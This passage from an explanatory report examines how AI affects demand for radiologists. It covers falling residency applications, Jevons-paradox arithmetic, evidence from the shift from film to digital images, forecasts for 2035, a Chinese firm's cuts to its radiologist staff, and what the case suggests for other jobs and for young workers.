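| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,475 | 85% |

A third of applicants failed to get a place in 2023. Weaker students, and those for whom radiology was a second choice, had good reason not to apply the next year. Deng expected applications to recover once students noticed that getting in had become easier.

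His other explanation is AI. Students remain unsure whether it will harm the specialty, and models that handle both text and images have made the question more prominent. The timing fits, since students applied for the 2023 Match in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and the fall in applicants began the following year. Students have also shown more interest in the part of radiology that software threatens least. Applicants to integrated interventional programs, which train doctors in procedures from the start, rose by 14 per cent between the 2023 and 2026 Matches, while diagnostic applicants fell. Interventional programs also added many places in those years, which may explain the rise.

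The fall in applicants slowed as the models improved, when it should have sped up if AI were the main cause. The number of applicants who ranked the usual programs fell by 7 per cent in 2024, 6 per cent in 2025 and 1 per cent in 2026. Among final-year students at American MD-granting schools, it rose slightly in 2026, from 1,038 to 1,050. AI probably explains some of the decline since 2023, and the crowding of that year probably explains at least as much, but no survey or Match table separates the two.

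The fall has not reduced the number of trainees so far, but it has used up most of the spare applicants. The applicants in the table outnumbered the matches by 660 in 2023 but by only 266 in 2026, partly because programs had added places. These surpluses are rough estimates, since some people rank only interventional programs or those that include the intern year. Some places also go unfilled before the surplus runs out, because students and programs don't always choose each other.

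The 2027 Match will be a harder test of the claim that predictions frighten students away from radiology. Its applicants chose their specialty after Mitchell Katz said that hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI, and after general AI models nearly matched radiologists at diagnosing difficult cases. If the number of applicants fell by another 15 per cent, the surplus would be gone, and fear of AI would start to reduce the number of new radiologists. Hospitals would see the effect in 2032, when that class finishes its residency.

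## Will faster reading mean more radiologists or fewer?

Faster reading is unlikely to reduce the number of radiologists hospitals need in the next few years, because scan numbers are growing and hospitals already have too few people to read them. Some people go further and say that AI itself raises the demand for radiologists. Mousa writes that "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become", and Hinton now gives a similar reason for why his forecast failed. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that technology executives brought up radiology several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and that a White House paper on AI and the economy did too.

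Nobody has shown that AI has had this effect. People usually cite the switch from film to digital images around 2000 as a precedent. It coincided with a boom in scanning, but a slump in radiologists' job prospects followed.

### When efficiency creates work

The idea that efficiency can create work is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Whether efficiency creates work depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the cost falls by 1 per cent.

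Suppose software multiplies the number of scans a radiologist can read in an hour by A, and the cost of a scan falls in proportion. If the elasticity is e, then compared with before:

number of scans = A^e

hours per scan = 1 ÷ A

hours needed = A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

The table shows what happens if reading becomes twice as fast (A = 2).

| Elasticity | Number of scans | Hours of radiologists' work |
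|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Faster reading increases radiologists' total hours only if the elasticity is above 1. At 0.5, hospitals do 41 per cent more scans but still need fewer radiologists, so a rise in scans alone does not show that the paradox is occurring.

The rule also makes the paradox look easier to achieve than it is, because it counts only the cost of reading a scan. Hospitals also pay for the scanner, the technologist and the building, and the patient may lose a morning's work. Suppose reading makes up a fifth of the total cost. Doubling the reading speed would then cut the total by only 10 per cent. To keep radiologists as busy as before, that cut would have to double the number of scans, which would take an elasticity of about 6.6.

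### When the price is a wait

Demand for scans may depend more on waiting time than on price. NHS patients pay nothing for a scan, many insured Americans pay only part of the cost, and the doctor who orders it usually pays nothing. But both doctor and patient notice how long the result takes.

Faster reading can shorten the wait for a report by much more than the time saved on each scan. The department in the earlier example received 105 scans a day, read 100 and built up a ten-day wait. If software let it read 110 a day, the backlog of 1,000 scans would disappear in 200 days and reports would arrive the same day again. Doctors who had stopped ordering scans because the results came too late might start again. This is the best argument that AI could lead doctors to order many more scans. But once the backlog is gone, reading even faster can't shorten the wait much, and faster reading does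 little for patients who are waiting for a scanner.

Emergency doctors may be the most sensitive to delays. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), Eric Christensen of the Neiman Institute says imaging can be "kind of a diagnostic shortcut" for a doctor who has no time for a full examination. Faster reports make that shortcut more attractive. Doctors also order scans to reduce their own legal risk, and they would do so however fast radiologists read.

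### From film to digital images

Radiologists used to read scans on sheets of film hung in front of a light, and staff carried the films around the hospital. A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores the images on a computer instead, so several doctors can look at the same scan at once.

Mousa uses the move away from film as an example of the Jevons paradox. Within a year of giving up film, radiologists at one hospital were each reading 27 per cent more plain X-rays and 98 per cent more CT scans. The typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had gone home, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

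The productivity figures are less reliable than they look. Mousa attributes them to Vancouver General Hospital, but they come from Montreal. According to Ridley, in *Electronic signatures trim turnaround times*, Luigi Lepanto, who led the research, worked at the University of Montreal Hospital. Lepanto, Paré and colleagues (2005), in *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation*, compared 90-day periods just before the switch, just after it and a year later. At that stage they put the gain for CT at 46 per cent, less than half the figure that Mousa quotes. The gain also coincided with the arrival of multi-slice scanners, which record several cross-sections at once.

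Lepanto and his colleagues measured productivity as the number of examinations per full-time radiologist. That number rises whenever a hospital scans more patients without hiring more radiologists, even if nobody reads faster. Researchers in Baltimore who timed radiologists found a smaller gain. Reading a CT scan on a screen took 16.2 per cent less time than on film, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study finds radiologists work faster when interpreting soft-copy CT*, so a radiologist could read about 19 per cent more scans in the same time.

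### How much of the growth did digital images cause?

The best evidence that digital images increased demand also comes from Baltimore. At its Veterans Affairs hospital, which gave up film, examinations per inpatient day rose by 82 per cent between 1993 and 1996. They rose by 38 per cent at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Philadelphia, which started from almost the same rate but still used film, and by 11 per cent at Veterans Affairs hospitals nationally. Examinations per outpatient visit rose by 21 per cent in Baltimore and 1 per cent in Philadelphia.

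Compared with Philadelphia, Baltimore's inpatient imaging grew by about a third (1.82 ÷ 1.38 = 1.32). That is more than the 19 per cent gain in reading speed, so if the CT figure held for other scans, each inpatient day took more of radiologists' time than before. This would be a case of the Jevons paradox, but the evidence comes from one hospital and its comparison.

Digital images also saved technologists time, however. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1998) found in *Effect of film-based versus filmless operation on the productivity of CT technologists* that technologists needed much less time for each CT examination because several of their slowest tasks disappeared. Scans became cheaper and easier to get. Software that helps only with reading should have a weaker effect.

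*Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* (Collin, Reeves and colleagues, 2008) compared an English hospital trust that installed a PACS in 2001–2 with three that had little or no digital imaging, and the results were mixed. CT scanning of inpatients grew more slowly at the trust with the PACS, but the odds that a patient would have a second CT scan within 48 hours more than doubled. CT scans at outpatient appointments rose roughly tenfold, but from almost nothing (0.02 per cent of appointments), and one of the other trusts had a similar rise. Plain X-rays per patient hardly changed.

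Other causes pushed up American scanning in the same years. Many doctors made money by sending their own patients for scans on machines they had bought. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the share of Medicare's imaging spending that went to doctors' offices rose from 58 to 64 per cent between 2000 and 2006. By 2006, spending on scans in doctors' offices ranged from $62 per patient in Vermont to $472 in Florida, a difference that digital images are unlikely to explain. AuntMinnie's *Self-referral boosts imaging use for private payors* reports a study by the economist Jean Mitchell of one private insurer's members in California. She found that their CT use rose by 54 per cent between 2000 and 2004 and their MRI use by 51 per cent, and linked the increase to doctors referring patients to themselves.

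Baltimore's gains over Philadelphia were about a fifth for outpatients and a third for inpatients. If the whole country had seen the same gains, digital images would explain between a third and a half of the 60 per cent growth. The true share is probably lower, given the English results and the effect of self-referral.

### The slump after 2006

American scanning soon stopped growing, although hospitals kept their digital systems. Use of CT by Medicare patients grew by 14.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, by 7.1 per cent in 2006 and by only 1.4 per cent in 2009, according to a study by David Lee of GE Healthcare and the economist Frank Levy, reported by Yee (2012) in *Health Affairs*. Among privately insured people aged 18 to 44, imaging rose by 37 per cent between 2003 and 2009, but nearly two-thirds of that gain had disappeared by 2016, according to *New study confirms stabilization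 of imaging use* (Yee, 2020).

MIT News reported that Lee and Levy thought the main reason was a change in insurance. Insurers increasingly required approval before a scan. The share of employees who had to pay at least the first $1,000 of their medical costs rose from 10 per cent in 2006 to 27 per cent in 2010. Congress also cut Medicare's fees for scans in doctors' offices.

Radiologists' capacity to read scans kept growing, and by 2007 demand was no longer keeping up. Their median salary had risen from $272,000 in 1998 to $426,000 in 2005, but Lee told Yee that the "seller's market" had become a buyer's market in which radiologists struggled to find jobs. According to Health Imaging, a recruiting firm ranked radiologists as the most sought-after specialists in 2003 and 18th in 2012. AuntMinnie's *JACR* (2014) reported that employers hired 1,069 radiologists in 2013, though a survey had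 suggested they would hire 1,526. A radiologist who had trained in the 1990s told Diagnostic Imaging, "When each radiologist is more productive, you need fewer."

The 60 per cent rise that Mousa cites ends in 2008, the peak year for imaging of Medicare patients, so it leaves out the slump that followed. Digital systems made radiologists more productive both before and after 2006, but radiologists prospered only while insurers paid freely for extra scans. Any extra demand that AI creates would also help them only if insurers paid freely for it.

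### How AI could add work

AI could give radiologists more to do in several ways:

- Shorter waits could lead doctors to order scans that they would otherwise do without.
- Cheaper reading could make new screening programmes affordable, or let existing ones invite more people.
- Software can look for conditions that the scan was not meant to find, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT or weak bones on a chest X-ray. A radiologist has to confirm these findings, and some lead to further scans. Langlotz assumes that this adds 2 per cent to the time spent interpreting CT scans and X-rays.
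- Radiologists have to check false alarms. Langlotz allows for detection software to lengthen the reading of CT and MRI scans by up to 5 per cent.
- AI can shorten the scan itself. If an MRI appointment took 20 minutes instead of 30, one scanner could take 24 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 16.
- Somebody has to monitor the software, a task that Langlotz did not include in his estimates.

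AI can raise demand for radiologists most directly by speeding up scanning, which produces more scans without making any of them quicker to read. In 2025 more British departments used AI to acquire images than to draft reports.

Nobody has isolated the effect of any of these on the number of scans since 2020. The number of scans and the use of AI have grown together, but CT scanning in English emergency departments was already growing quickly when few hospitals had AI. British departments report mixed effects of AI on workload, but their answers don't show whether AI led doctors to order more scans.

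In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists using AI recalled slightly more women, but this added far less work than they saved by doing fewer readings. The trial could not show whether reducing the reading work leads to more screening, because the programme had already decided which women to invite. Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals that adopt a tool with similar hospitals that don't, as in the comparison of Baltimore and Philadelphia, and counting both scans and radiologists' hours.

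### How quickly growth absorbs a gain

Growth in the number of scans can keep radiologists busy whether or not AI causes it. Radiologists in Vancouver spent 36 per cent of the day reading scans. If software halved that time, they would save 18 per cent of their day and could handle 22 per cent more scans (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). The table shows how long the number of scans would take to grow by that much.

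| Rate of growth | Per year | Years to absorb the gain |
|---|---|---|
| UK, CT and MRI in 2024 | 8% | 2.6 |
| UK, complex scans, average for 2020–2025 | 5.9% | 3.5 |
| US projection to 2055, fastest-growing type of scan | 0.8% | 25 |
| US projection to 2055, slowest-growing type of scan | 0.5% | 38 |

Growth would absorb the whole gain in three or four years at the British rates, but would take most of the three decades or longer at the American rates. For radiologists who read for 80 per cent of the day, halving the reading time raises output by 67 per cent, and even growth of 8 per cent a year would take six to seven years to absorb that.

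The British rate differs from the American one mainly because it includes the effect of doctors ordering more scans for each patient. It is based on past scans, whereas the American rate is a projection by the Neiman Institute that holds scans per person at their 2022 level and counts only population growth and ageing.

The institute also calculated that American CT use would be 45 per cent higher in 2055 if recent trends lasted until 2030 and 59 per cent higher if they lasted until 2035, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* (2025). If scans per person stayed at the current level, the increase would be 25 per cent. These figures imply that CT scans per person were rising by nearly 2 per cent a year. Population growth and ageing bring the total increase to about 2.6 per cent a year, which would absorb the gain from faster reading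 in about eight years.

The number of scans may be growing faster still in America. Langlotz cites a near doubling of CT, MRI and similar scans in the past decade, or about 7 per cent a year. Growth at that rate would absorb the gain in under three years. The institute took its trends from 2018 to 2022, and the pandemic may have depressed them.

The UK could use the gain immediately. If each scan took 18 per cent less work, the country would need about 5,900 full-time-equivalent consultants instead of 7,175. Even if the number of scans stopped growing, that would still be about 1,000 more than it has.

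### A larger gain

Langlotz expects a larger effect from AI than the one in this example. He estimated how 15 uses of AI would change each of a radiologist's tasks over five years and concluded that the same scans would take radiologists 33 per cent fewer hours, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. Most of the saving comes from two uses. Reports drafted by AI would cut interpretation time by 20 per cent, and software would clear half of mammograms and 40 per cent of plain X-rays without a doctor, which American rules don't currently allow. Many of the figures are his own judgement because nobody has measured the effects, and he regards the total as the upper end of what is likely.

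Langlotz argues that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the time saved by faster reading, but by his own figures radiologists would work about 5 per cent fewer hours in five years than now. If scans double in ten years, they grow by 41 per cent in five, and a 33 per cent saving in time then gives 1.41 × 0.67 = 0.95. His lowest estimate of the saving gives about 22 per cent more hours, and his highest about 28 per cent fewer. A country with a shortage could absorb a 5 per cent fall without anyone losing a job, but a 28 per cent fall would probably bring back the job market of 2012.

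### Three forecasts for 2035

Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten disagree about which of these outcomes is likely. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment and AI, and Korchi and Agten are radiologists. Each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035 without consulting the others. All three expect AI to do much more of the routine reading, with radiologists still accountable for the results. The first three columns of the table summarise their forecasts, and the last describes evidence that would support each one.

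| Forecast | Number of radiologists | What it assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion (Korchi) | Grows | AI increases demand for imaging by more than it increases each radiologist's output | Hospitals that adopt AI do more scans than similar ones that don't, and hire more radiologists |
| Concentration (Beger) | Falls | Each radiologist's output grows faster than the number of scans | Vacancies and training places disappear while scans keep growing, and pay holds up |
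| Stratification (Agten) | Falls, with very unequal jobs | Software reads routine scans alone and needs only a cheap human check | Pay for remote, routine work falls while pay for subspecialists holds up or rises |

Korchi expects AI to extract new information from scans, such as a patient's likely prognosis, and radiologists to take on more complex cases and talk to more patients. His forecast depends on the Jevons paradox, or at least on new uses of imaging that insurers will pay for. What happened in Baltimore supports the forecast, but the years after 2006 give reason for doubt. Korchi holds shares in many companies that would benefit if he is right, including several that make imaging AI.

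More output per radiologist means fewer radiologists only where demand grows more slowly than that output. Beger goes too far in arguing that it means fewer radiologists per department, and that automation has worked this way in every industry that adopted it at scale. At one London hospital that went digital, monthly examinations rose by 30 per cent between 2002 and 2006 and the number of radiologists rose by 15 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*. The hospital needed more radiologists even though each did about 13 per cent more examinations.

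Beger cites a 2026 article by Renato Cuocolo and Merel Huisman in European Radiology that calls the idea that AI only assists doctors a "myth". The American Medical Association's billing rules similarly include a category of "augmentative" software, which by definition doesn't replace doctors' work. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Augmented AI and AMA Thinking* (2026) asks whether this is wishful thinking. The label describes what the software does on one scan and gives little indication of how it affects employment. If a tool that only advises radiologists lets four of them do the work of five, a department can manage with four.

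Beger forecasts that the remaining radiologists will have better but harder jobs, because only ambiguous, rare or risky scans will reach them. Trainees learn to recognise unusual findings partly by reading thousands of ordinary scans, so those who leave ordinary scans to software may never acquire the skill. Beger and colleagues call this "never-skilling" and treat it as an open question.

Agten divides the profession into three groups. A small group of well-paid subspecialists handles the hardest cases and supervises the AI. A second does ultrasound and procedures, which software can't perform. The third and largest is a low-paid remote workforce that checks AI output. Ward reported in *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?* that Agten and Heathcote Ruthven argued in an article that most of the gains from AI will go to employers, software companies and private-equity firms.

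The third group would be poorly paid only if there were a surplus of radiologists who could do routine work and had no better options. While employers are competing for radiologists, few would accept such jobs. Agten's forecast therefore probably requires demand to fall first, as it does in Beger's forecast. It also requires regulators to let software read routine scans with only a light human check. It has the least direct evidence of the three forecasts, because no country has autonomous reading on that scale.

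When Beger and colleagues published the job descriptions online, Beger's version drew the most support among the readers who shared their results. Readers who used AI at work tended towards Beger or Agten, and those without such experience towards Korchi. This is weak evidence because the readers were few and self-selected. Several commenters raised the Jevons paradox and pointed out that hospitals had used the time saved by PACS and speech recognition to get through more scans.

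All three forecasts depend on what happens to the work other than reading. If British complex scans go on growing by 5.9 per cent a year, there will be 77 per cent more in 2035 than in 2025. Suppose that by then software does all the reading, which now takes 48 per cent of consultants' time. If the remaining 52 per cent of the work grows as fast as complex scans, the UK will need about 6,600 consultants, a third more than it has now. If that work doesn't grow, about 3,700 will be enough, nearly a quarter fewer than now.

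## What does the case suggest for other professions?

The radiology case suggests that AI can take over part of a job without reducing the number of people who do it, as long as the rest of the job needs a person and demand for the service keeps growing. Many jobs don't meet those conditions, including some in radiology. A Chinese company that sells health checks cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 after it began using software to read every scan first.

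### The argument from radiology to other jobs

People who cite radiology to reassure other workers usually rely on four claims:

1. Radiology is one of the easiest skilled jobs to automate.
2. Software has learned to do its main task.
3. Radiologists have kept their jobs and their pay.
4. Whatever protected radiologists protects most other skilled workers too.

Mousa bases the claim that radiology is easy to automate on its digital images, clear benchmarks and repeatable tasks. These made radiology the obvious candidate in 2016, but by the same standard other work may now be easier to automate. Software developers, for example, work mostly in text and can check a program by running it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in a widely used software-engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024.

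Software has only partly learned radiologists' main task. It matches them on many single findings, but nobody has shown that it can handle an ordinary week of CT and MRI scans alone. Radiologists did far better than the best AI model on the difficult cases in the first RadLE test, three months after the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that, as far as he could tell, there was no identified task at which they beat AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). That gap has since nearly closed, but for most of the decade radiologists worked beside software that could do only part of their main task, so their experience is weak evidence about what happens to a job once software can do all of its main task.

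The claim that radiologists have kept their jobs holds for American hospitals. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that headcounts alone can't prove it, because the supply of radiologists is limited and a fall in demand could lower their pay without reducing their number. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their average salary rose 9 per cent in 2025, to $571,000. The claim is less certain outside the United States, as the Chinese company's experience shows.

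### A company that needed fewer radiologists

iKang runs more than 150 health-check centres in China and reads 7 to 8 million images a year, mainly for employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how it reorganised the reading. Each centre used to have two or three radiologists, who read its images from scratch. iKang tried out AI in a few places from 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025. The software now marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement. The company estimates that this halved the reading time. It also moved most of the work to 16 regional centres, which receive the images over the internet.

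Halving the reading time would by itself have reduced the need from 400 radiologists to about 200. Pooling the work probably explains much of the further fall to 160, since a small centre has to employ somebody even on quiet days. iKang also began paying bonuses for extra reading.

These radiologists did little except read images, because a general physician at each centre combined the images with the patient's other results and wrote the final report. The number of images stayed about the same, so the radiologists had no extra images to fill the time they saved. A radiologist still had to read every scan, and some centres kept one on site to satisfy local rules. Requiring a doctor to read each scan therefore doesn't prevent a fall in the number of doctors if each of them can read two and a half times as many.

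All these figures come from the company. Gong and colleagues don't say what happened to the 240 radiologists who left, and their title slightly overstates their evidence. iKang chose whom to keep based on ability, error rate and reliability as well as seniority, and those who stayed were generally, but not always, more experienced.

The result at iKang looks like the opposite of the result at the Mayo Clinic, where the radiology staff grew by 55 per cent in a decade. But the Mayo Clinic's radiologists work in a hospital, where they do procedures and advise other doctors. Radiologists at companies that read scans remotely have jobs more like those at iKang.

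### Why automating one task can make a worker more valuable

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models employers as assigning each task to a person or a machine. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), and new technology also creates tasks that people do better (the reinstatement effect). Checking whether a hospital's AI tools still work properly is one such new task. Reinstatement doesn't always offset displacement. The paper attributes slower American employment growth over three decades partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

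Lists of tasks can mislead if they treat the tasks as independent. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* that in most work each kind of input is essential, so a machine that improves one task usually makes the others more valuable. He takes this idea from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, in which one weak step can ruin the whole product. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

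Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to automation. They multiply the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them:

output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

How well a person does a task depends on the time they spend on it, and in Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, quality rises in proportion to that time. Suppose a worker spends an hour on each of five tasks and reaches a quality of 1 on all of them. If a machine takes over some of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can divide the five hours among the rest.

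| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | no worker | 1 |

With one task automated, output is 1.25⁴ = 2.44 times what it was. Output rises even if the machine is worse than the worker, as long as its quality is more than 0.41 (1 ÷ 2.44) times the worker's, because the worker can give more attention to the other four tasks.

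The example exaggerates the gain, because a radiologist who spends five times as long with a surgeon does not give advice five times as good. It does show why a machine that does most of a job can make the worker more valuable, while one that does the whole job replaces the worker. But it covers only one worker's output, not how many workers are needed. If output per worker rises 2.4 times and demand does not grow, the employer needs only 41 per cent of the staff.

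Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. Between 1988 and 2004, after banks installed cash machines, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by over 40 per cent. American banks employed about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. Tellers handled less cash and sold more loans and credit cards. The example offers only limited reassurance, because part of the growth in branches came from deregulation, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce, and the figures end before most people banked by phone.

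The effect on pay and employment also depends on which tasks software takes over, according to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans describes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. When software takes the routine part of a job, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay can rise while employment falls. Taking the difficult part can have the opposite effect, because more people can then do the job. iKang fits the first pattern, since it raised the basic salaries of the radiologists it kept.

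### Which jobs have radiologists' protection?

Whether a person keeps the remaining tasks also depends on how easily an employer can split the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) shows that AI takes tasks away from workers whose jobs are easy to split, but only helps those whose jobs are hard to split. According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, a job is hard to split when one person has to be liable for everything, when doing one task improves another, or when all the tasks require the same background knowledge. iKang had already separated reading from the rest of the doctor's work, which made the work easy to reorganise.

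The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas argues that a company gains little from automating one task out of 20, because it still has to pay someone for the other 19. If a job consists of a single task, automating it saves the whole wage. This makes long-haul truck drivers more vulnerable than management consultants, although AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks.

Five things protected hospital radiologists: plenty of work besides reading scans, growing demand, a legal duty to sign reports, the serious consequences of errors, and controlled entry to the profession. The table rates five other occupations on the same factors, using rough judgements.

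| Occupation | Work beyond the automated task | Demand can grow | Legal duty to sign, costly errors | Controlled entry | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging technologists | Nearly all, since they position patients and run scanners | Yes | Partly | Yes | One hire per four job postings in the San Francisco Bay Area in the past year |
| Accountants | A lot, such as advice | Probably | Yes for audits, less for bookkeeping | For some roles | Spreadsheets in the 1990s moved them towards advisory work, but this predates generative AI |
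| Software developers | A lot for senior staff, less for beginners | Probably | Rarely | No | Young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground up to June 2026 |
| Long-haul truck drivers | Little | Limited | Costly errors | Licence only | Driverless trucks carry goods commercially on some routes |
| Content moderators | Little | Yes | Rarely | No | Machines make 94 per cent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram |

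Imaging technologists look the safest of the five. Jones and his co-author report that the Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. That comparison doesn't measure what patients need, and another reason for caution is that both writers run training programmes. The hiring figure is better evidence, and so is the regional median pay of about $142,000 for a job that doesn't require a bachelor's degree.

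The example of accountants comes from Christoph Herpfer, who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people had expected spreadsheets to wipe out the profession. He gave no employment figures. He concluded that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI doesn't come close to doing everything people can do.

The moderation figures are shares of decisions, not of jobs. If machines make 94 per cent of decisions, people have as much work as before only if the total has grown about 17-fold (1 ÷ 0.06). At 98 per cent, it must have grown 50-fold. That may have happened, because software can check posts that no company would have paid a person to look at. Mousa uses moderation as an example of work where conditions differ from those in radiology, although she thinks many sophisticated office jobs are more like radiology.

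### The canary that survived

Several writers have described radiologists as the canary in the coal mine for AI's effect on jobs. Miners used to take canaries underground because toxic gas killed the birds before it harmed people. Gans argues that a living canary is stronger evidence than a dead one, because a living bird means the air is probably safe, while a dead one may have died of something else. By the same reasoning, radiology's survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers generally, though its collapse would not have proved that other jobs would disappear. Gans calls the signal very informative but not perfect.

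His reasoning works only if radiologists face the same conditions as workers in other professions. West argues that they don't, because the law, billing rules and malpractice insurance stand in the way of replacing them. He checked a random sample of 10 AI radiology products and found that patients could not legally use any of them without a professional. Only one had a billing code, and providers could use that code only together with human work.

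A reader who posts as titotal objected that hospitals, not patients, would buy these products and would then stop sending scans to radiologists. Titotal added that some of the legal restrictions may exist because the software doesn't work well enough, in which case they are evidence about AI as well as about law. West accepted that the products are probably no more clearly safe than eyeglasses, which also require a licensed professional. But he called that a very high standard, and said most workers don't have that kind of protection.

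How much this matters is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI is the kind of technology that destroys skilled jobs on a large scale. If it is, radiologists had an 80 per cent chance of being hit by now. If it isn't, they had a 10 per cent chance of losing work for other reasons. Since they survived, the probability that AI destroys jobs falls from 50 to 18 per cent:

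(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

If the law protected radiologists so well that they had only a 20 per cent chance of losing jobs even if AI does destroy jobs, their survival lowers the probability that it does only from 50 to 47 per cent. Where radiology falls between these two cases is debatable, but iKang's experience suggests that demand and other work protected radiologists at least as much as the law did.

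For most of the decade, radiologists also faced narrow tools that each answered one question. The general models of 2026 can identify many diseases on many kinds of scan, and they can complete long, multi-step office tasks such as writing, testing and correcting a program. A job that was safe from many separate tools may therefore be at risk from one model that can do what all of them do.

The effect could also come late. *Workflows and Automation* explains why automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones may change output very little. Workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves because the practice makes them better at the others. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect, because an employer can then hand the whole group over to machines. Similarly, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gains arrive only once AI can do several steps in a row without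 a person in between.

A reader of Imas's article concluded that if companies invest heavily in automation only when one task is left, workers with many tasks will become more valuable for years and then suddenly lose their jobs. A hospital may keep hiring radiologists after software starts clearing normal X-rays, and again after it starts drafting CT reports, so those years would give little warning of the job losses. Mousa also accepts that sharp increases in AI capability could change the outcome, and she offers radiology as a model for the first years of AI in an occupation.

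### Fewer openings for beginners

The best evidence of harm outside radiology concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

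The 19 per cent figure compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and risen to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would put the more exposed ones at about 89. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, according to a Chinese account of the paper, 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作*. The gap was about 15 per cent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in under a year.

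Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The same account lists the researchers' own cautions:

- the gap shrinks when they allow for education
- part of the trend began before generative AI was widespread
- the gap is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys
- the result becomes more sensitive to the choice of method when they allow for how much each company was hiring overall

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates and that others blamed overhiring by technology companies. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management thinks beginners are struggling because employers are neither hiring nor firing many people. The earlier version of the paper partly answers these objections. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent relative decline even after allowing for shocks to individual companies, and the result held when they left out technology firms.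 The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist workers.

Two news articles published within two weeks of each other in September 2026 reached different conclusions about AI's effect on graduate jobs. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) described New York City's job postings as a bloodbath for new computer science graduates. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) described a report that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. Both can be true, since computer science graduates are a small share of all graduates. AI probably explains some of the gap between computer science graduates and graduates overall, but no one has yet measured how much.

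Beginners are vulnerable because they often do the work that AI does well, such as searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows how a senior job can survive because its tasks belong together, while the junior role responsible for the automated task disappears.

Radiology is a poor guide to whether AI will reduce the hiring of beginners in other professions, because its beginners don't compete for ordinary jobs. Hospitals and governments pay for a set number of training places, and American diagnostic radiology programs offered 15 per cent more of them in 2026 than in 2018. A software company doesn't have to hire a set number of beginners, so it can hire fewer if AI can do their work for less.

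### Learning to catch the machine's mistakes

Even where training places remain, trainees may never acquire a skill because software does the work, a problem called never-skilling. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that trainees need to struggle with hard scans and find out why they were wrong. Beger and colleagues distinguish never-skilling from deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose skills, and mis-skilling, in which trainees pick up the software's mistakes.

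Experience matters for safety because the radiologist who signs the report is supposed to notice when the software is wrong. In the mammogram experiment with false suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were misled less often than the least experienced. A generation of radiologists that never built up that experience could catch few of the software's errors. The case for keeping a person in charge would then be weaker, even if the software had not improved.

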